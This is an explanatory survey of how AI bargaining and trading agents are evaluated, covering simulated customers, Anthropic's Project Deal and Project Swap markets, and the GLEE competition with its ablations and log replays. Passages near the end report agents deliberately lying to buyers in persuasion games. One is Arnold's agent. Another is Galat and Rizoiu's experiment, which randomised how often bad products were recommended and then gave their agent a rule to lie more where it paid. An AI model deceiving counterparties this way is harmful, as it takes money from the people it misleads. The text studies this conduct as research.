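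Models also fail to reproduce people's decisions to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at the same points in real sales conversations. The simulated customers were too cooperative and stayed when real customers left, even when the prompt allowed them to leave.

Small errors of this kind add up over a long negotiation. If 10% of the remaining real customers left after each turn, 65% would be gone after ten turns, compared with 18% if 2% of simulated customers left each time. An aggressive seller that drives people away could look excellent in simulation because customers who would have left in reality stay to accept its final price.

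## Can live markets and competitions supply the missing comparisons?

Researchers who distrust simulated customers can let agents trade for real people. But they usually lack comparisons, as companies with logs do, because each deal happens once, with one agent on each side. Some recent projects get comparisons by running the same market several times, or by changing an agent's rules while it plays live opponents.

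### Four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting anyone.

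Anthropic ran four markets at once with the same employees, goods and instructions. In Runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, represented everyone. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees carried out only the 186 deals from Run A, worth just over $4,000 in total. They learned which run was real only after answering a survey about all four.

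With only 69 people, chance could still have given one model's users much more attractive goods. Anthropic therefore compared each person with themselves, using a regression with person fixed effects:

Deals = αᵢ + β × Opus + error

The variable Opus is 1 if the person had that model in that run and 0 otherwise. The constant αᵢ captures everything about person i that stays the same in both runs, such as the number and appeal of their items. β is the effect of having the stronger model. This invented example has three people.

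| | Run B | Run C | Opus minus Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 deals (Opus) | 8 deals (Haiku) | +3 |
| Ben | 2 deals (Haiku) | 3 deals (Opus) | +1 |
| Cara | 10 deals (Haiku) | 10 deals (Haiku) | |

The simple average is higher for Haiku, at 7.5 deals compared with 7 for Opus, because Cara has popular items and got Haiku twice. The fixed-effects estimate excludes Cara and averages the other two participants' differences between the two models, which gives two extra deals with Opus.

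In the real data, Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users, far too large a difference to attribute to chance. This is a big advantage, since the average participant took part in between five and six deals per run. But some of the extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent wanted, one user gains a deal and the other loses one, and both changes widen the measured gap. At the extreme, Opus users might each have gained one deal and Haiku users each lost one, so giving everyone Opus would add no deals. Comparing the total number of deals in the two kinds of market would help to settle this, but with two markets of each kind, the comparison could reveal only a large difference.

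Anthropic analyzed prices with item fixed effects, which compare the same item across runs. Over all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so each effect was about an eighth of the average price. One seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus.

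These estimates are less reliable than the one for deals because nobody assigned the trades. Agents chose whom to deal with, and an item has a price only if it sold. Anthropic notes that the estimated effects may be too large if Opus agents found better opportunities. The estimates can't separate finding a keener buyer from haggling better, though a user benefits just as much from either.

### What the trades were worth to people

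One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A log would record a completed deal at an agreed price, although the second snowboard may have been worth very little to him. The interviews recorded the lowest prices sellers would accept, but the results don't include what each purchase was worth to its buyer, so nobody can calculate the surplus.

The survey is a rough substitute. Of the people who answered, 28 had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each run, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference on average. Opus users also rated their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could also be chance.

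Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to establish this. Of these 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus run. If the same share of all such people did, a study would need about 170 of them to detect the preference reliably. The difference in ratings is compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a 0.7-point preference for Opus. Better prices would also have earned someone with an average number of deals only about $15 in total, which might matter less to them than whether they liked what they bought.

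Anthropic also reports that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions people gave. Participants who asked their agents to bargain hard did not clearly sell more items, sell at higher prices or pay less when buying. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Participants chose their instructions but not their models, so the comparisons between instructions could reflect other differences between people. The estimates are also imprecise. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the published statistics imply a margin of about ±$4, so these instructions might have saved buyers more than Opus did.

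### Ranking the books before trading them

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading. Each employee's agent then tried to swap the book for one the employee would like better. Each employee also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a measure of payoffs that did not depend on how any agent traded.

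Agents' rankings of the ten books agreed with their users' rankings on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for trading. If these pairs are typical, an agent that swaps a book for one it thinks its user prefers will make the user worse off 39% of the time.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Rankings can separate the effect of missing information from that of poor trading. Suppose the best possible exchange would give people their second choice on average, a perfect exchange based on the agents' mistaken rankings would give them their fourth, and the actual trading gives them something halfway between their fourth and fifth. Mistaken rankings then account for two places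 of the loss and poor trading for half a place, so a longer interview would help these users more than an agent that negotiates better.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the experimenters themselves varied the instructions. Still, which matters more depends on the models and instructions tested. Liang and Xu tested prompts with a wide range of patience and found that instructions mattered more.

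The rankings also make reruns easier to evaluate. Once someone has ranked the books, a researcher can score a new allocation without asking them anything more, whereas participants in Project Deal had to look at the results of each run before they could say which they preferred. But rankings don't show how much more a person wants their first choice than their second. And although dozens of reruns average out the luck in agents' play, the results still reflect the tastes of the same group of employees.

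### A score that depends on the hour

The GLEE Competition ran from August 1 to 29, 2026, with $6,000 in prizes. The payoffs were known exactly, but the opponents were whoever had entered. Several entrants ran experiments during the competition, and these are more informative than the final standings.

The organisers scored each payoff by its percentile among comparable games. With this percentile written as a number z between 0 and 1, the rating for one game was

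G = 2000 + 8000 × (z − 0.5)

so one percentile point was worth 80 rating points. After each game, the agent's overall rating R moved a small step towards G:

New R = R + η × (G − R)

For experienced agents, η was 0.2%, so about half of the rating came from the last 350 games. The leaderboard also pulled new agents' ratings towards a starting value of 1000, but this had little effect after a few hundred games.

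A percentile score measures how many past payoffs an agent beats rather than how much money it earns. Suppose 40% of past payoffs in a configuration were exactly $5,000. Raising a payoff from $4,999 to $5,001 would move an agent past all of them, while raising it from $6,000 to $8,000 might move it past only a few. A person who wanted an agent to bargain for them would care far more about the $2,000 gain than the $2 gain.

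An agent's rating could also change while its play stayed the same. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* that their main agent rose to 2,431 points and fourth place in bargaining on August 29, then lost nearly 400 points within a day. Both before and after the drop, it reached agreement in 99% of its games and got about 49% of the money. The ratings of their four other agents moved with it, so a change in the pool was the likely cause. Over 18 hours, the share of near-equal offers that the same named opponents accepted also fell from 45% to 33%. An entrant who changed an agent's rules during those hours could easily have blamed the new rules for the lower acceptance rate.

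Srivastava and Aglan entered four copies of their rule-based agent, and all four had the same rules by the end of the competition. The copies' final bargaining ratings were 1987, 2031, 2168 and 2231, a range of 244 points. A gap of that size between two different entrants is therefore weak evidence that one bargains better than the other.

### One change, tested live and from the log

A concurrent ablation avoids the problem of a changing pool. It runs a system alongside a copy with one part removed or altered, to measure what that part contributes. For 45 hours, Srivastava and Aglan ran one copy of their agent with altered bargaining rules alongside two that kept the existing rules. The altered copy offered an even split whenever it moved first. It also accepted early offers that matched the lower quartile of past payoffs.

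Each copy played about 8,000 games. The altered copy closed 66% of its games in the first round, compared with about 50% for the two unaltered copies, but it scored 188 ± 60 points lower per game, or about 2.4 percentile points. The unaltered copies differed from each other by only 19 ± 74 points, as expected of identical agents. All scores are percentiles among payoffs in the original GLEE dataset, so the standard of comparison stayed fixed. The three copies did not face exactly the same opponents, but comparing games against the same named opponents gave a similar loss of 207 ± 76 points.

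The researchers also estimated the effect of the altered rules by replaying logged games with a program in place of each opponent. The program repeats the opponent's recorded offers in order, whatever the agent does, and accepts any offer above a fixed threshold. If the real opponent refused 40% of the money and later accepted 48%, the program draws a plausible threshold from between those two values. When the recorded offers run out, the program makes a few small concessions and then no more.

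In replay, the altered rules lowered scores by 379 ± 38 points on games from August 25 to 27 and by 356 ± 37 on games from August 28 to 30. These effects were in the same direction as the live effect but about twice as large. Srivastava and Aglan warn that replay may exaggerate effects because the opponents don't react. For example, a real opponent might answer an even split with a fairer offer, while a replayed one repeats the offer it made in response to a different opening.

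This is a rare measurement of how wrong a counterfactual estimate from a log can be, but the opponents may not explain all of the gap. The live test compared the altered rules with the agent's August 24 rules, while the replay compared them with the final version, which included the researchers' later improvements. In another replay, the final version beat the rules used from August 22 to 24 by 135 ± 35 points, so the stronger baseline could account for much of the gap. Replaying the games from those 45 hours with the August 24 rules as the baseline would show how much.

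Other replays show the limits of the log more clearly. The final agent used past payoffs to set limits on what it demanded and accepted. It also had separate safeguards, such as never offering a human opponent less than 37% of the money. The table shows how removing these rules changed its score on games from August 28 to 30.

| Rules removed | Change in all replays | Change where the log fixed every opponent move |
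|---|---|---|
| Limits based on past payoffs | −330 | −429 |
| Safeguards | −1,020 | 0 |
| Both, leaving only equilibrium play | −2,006 | −678 |

The safeguards appear to add about 1,000 points, but the whole effect comes from replays in which the program had to guess what the opponent would do. In those replays the opponents had stopped conceding, and real opponents might not have stopped. This is the overlap problem in off-policy evaluation. The recorded decisions determined at least 81% of opponents' replies to the final policy, but as few as 34% for some of the versions that differed most from it.

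Galat and Rizoiu tested a rule, learned from game records, that estimated what the agent could expect to earn after refusing an offer. The games were collected while opponents were becoming tougher, and the rule undervalued refusing, so the agent asked for too little and accepted offers it should have refused. In a live trial of about 2,300 games, the rule scored 2.2 percentile points lower than the existing one, with an interval from −4.3 to 0, and they dropped it.

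### Equilibrium formulas against live opponents

Srivastava and Aglan's agent scored at least 418 points lower in every replay period when it played the equilibrium without either set of rules, even where the log fixed the opponent's moves. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes similar losses in live games. Arnold's agent calculated its offers and decisions from standard theory and used a language model only to write messages.

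When money barely lost value between rounds, the bargaining formula set the agent's demand at all of the money or none of it, so Arnold restricted the agent's share to between 30% and 70%. The agent also estimated its opponent's discount factor, a measure of patience, from the opponent's demands. A single unusual demand could raise the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92, which turned a fair opening offer into a large concession.

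In persuasion, the theoretical rate of lying assumes that the buyer judges each round separately, but actual buyers remembered earlier rounds. When they caught the agent in one lie, they bought less for the rest of the game, and the agent lost more than the lie had earned. The agent made a related mistake as a buyer. It kept giving dishonest sellers another chance because each product's quality is independent of the last, although the sellers' honesty was not independent from round to round. In a sample of 102 games, 4.2% of these second-chance purchases were good, compared with 76.3% of purchases from sellers it trusted.

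Arnold added rules to fix these problems but did not test the agent in live play with the parts that model the opponent removed. Against 11 kinds of programmed opponent, removing the part that estimates trust raised the agent's average persuasion score from 0.269 to 0.312. Arnold argues that this part was still worth having because it protected the agent from deceptive sellers in live play. That is plausible, but only a concurrent test like the one above could show it.

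Live play does not make a correlation causal either. In Arnold's persuasion games, buyers purchased after 65.8% of messages that appealed to loyalty and 30.9% of those that appealed to care. With 9,337 messages, such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. But half of the messages that appealed to care honestly advised the buyer not to buy. Among sales pitches, the rates were 68.4% and 49.8%, and even this gap may be misleading because the agent chose its appeals based on what had worked before. When Galat and Rizoiu assigned wording at random, the purchase rate was 4.4 percentage points lower for rhetorical messages than for a plain template, though the difference could be due to chance.

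Zhang and colleagues tested whether a structured description of the opponent helps an agent, but their live comparison was too small to settle the question. In their equation-based simulator, the description improved the agent's average score in negotiation, slightly lowered it in bargaining and made almost no difference in persuasion. In 334 live games of each type, the estimated gains were 2.5 percentile points in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion, and all three intervals included zero.

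Results like these were likely from the start. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29 points. With 334 games split equally between two versions of an agent, the margin of error on the difference in their average percentiles is about ±6 points. Reliably detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take about 2,100 games per version. The competition could have supplied that many, since Zhang and colleagues' agents played 298,357 games in 15 days.

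### How much lying will buyers tolerate?

Galat and Rizoiu ran a much larger experiment on deception in the persuasion game. They preregistered it, fixing the design and analysis before seeing the results. Their agents recommended every good product and some of the bad ones. For each game, a program randomly set the probability of recommending a bad product to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They assigned 7,391 games this way and used the 6,425 with standard or yes-or-no messages for the main tests.

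In configurations where a buyer at least breaks even on average by buying everything, recommending every product raised sales from 61% of rounds to 81%. This was about half the increase expected in theory, since a buyer who did the calculation would follow every recommendation. In configurations where buying everything loses money, recommending every product lowered sales by 6.7 percentage points compared with honest recommendations.

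A seller's lies can take money from the buyer even when the buyer still gains overall. Suppose half of the products are good, a good one is worth $300, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $100. If the seller is honest and recommends only the good products, the buyer gains $100 a round on average and the seller $50. If the seller recommends everything and the buyer always buys, the buyer gains $50 on average and the seller $100.

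Buyers also adjusted to what they experienced. Sellers who recommended everything sold 78% of their products in the first round, but by the sixth round their rate had fallen to 46%, the same as the honest sellers' rate. Galat and Rizoiu point out that they measured purchases, not trust. Many of the buyers were programs, so the result may not describe how people respond to lies. The published margins of error also do not account for the fact that the same buyers could appear in many games.

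The experiment led to a smaller improvement than its main result suggests. The researchers gave their main agent a new rule that made it lie more in the configurations where lying had helped. In an eight-hour test, the agent sold 3.8 percentage points more with this rule than with the old one, with an interval from −3.0 to 10.7. The main experiment had measured the gain over complete honesty, but under the old rule the agent already lied late in the game.

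Live experiments can also fail to apply the treatment they are meant to test. Galat and Rizoiu's agents sent the standard message for 54 minutes in games that should have had persuasive wording, and one setting in their main agent did not work for about 32 hours. Galat and Rizoiu found these errors by comparing the agents' recorded moves with the experiment's design.

### Realism, labels, repetition and cost

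| Design | What was at stake | Payoff labels | What researchers could repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | People's own belongings and money | Sellers' minimum prices, and people's rankings of the results | The whole market, run four times | About $6,900 in gift cards |
| Project Swap | A book to take home | Each person's ranking of ten books | Every trading floor, dozens of times | A short chat and a donated book per person |
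| GLEE Competition | A share of $6,000 in prizes | Exact, set by the rules | The same configurations, but with changing opponents | The prizes, plus entrants' computing |
| Replay of competition logs | Nothing | Exact | Any recorded game, with programs as opponents | Computing only |

Project Deal had the most realistic stakes, but its participants were volunteers from one AI company and all of their agents were Claude models. One seller told their agent to be nice because the buyers were coworkers, and strangers might have bargained harder. The GLEE Competition had a much wider range of opponents, but they played for rank in invented games.

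Live tests are cheap when agents follow fixed rules. Srivastava and Aglan's main agent played 117,280 games without a language model, so it had no model costs. The same tests would cost far more with a leading model making every decision, especially in the long persuasion games.

Organisers could measure payoffs in a market like Project Deal much better with little extra work. Before trading began, they could show each participant 20 of the listed items, chosen at random, and ask for the most they would pay for each. With 69 participants, this would produce 1,380 values. Whenever an agent bought an item its user had valued, the organisers could calculate the buyer's gain and use the seller's stated minimum to estimate the surplus. They could also reuse these values in any later rerun of the market with a new model.
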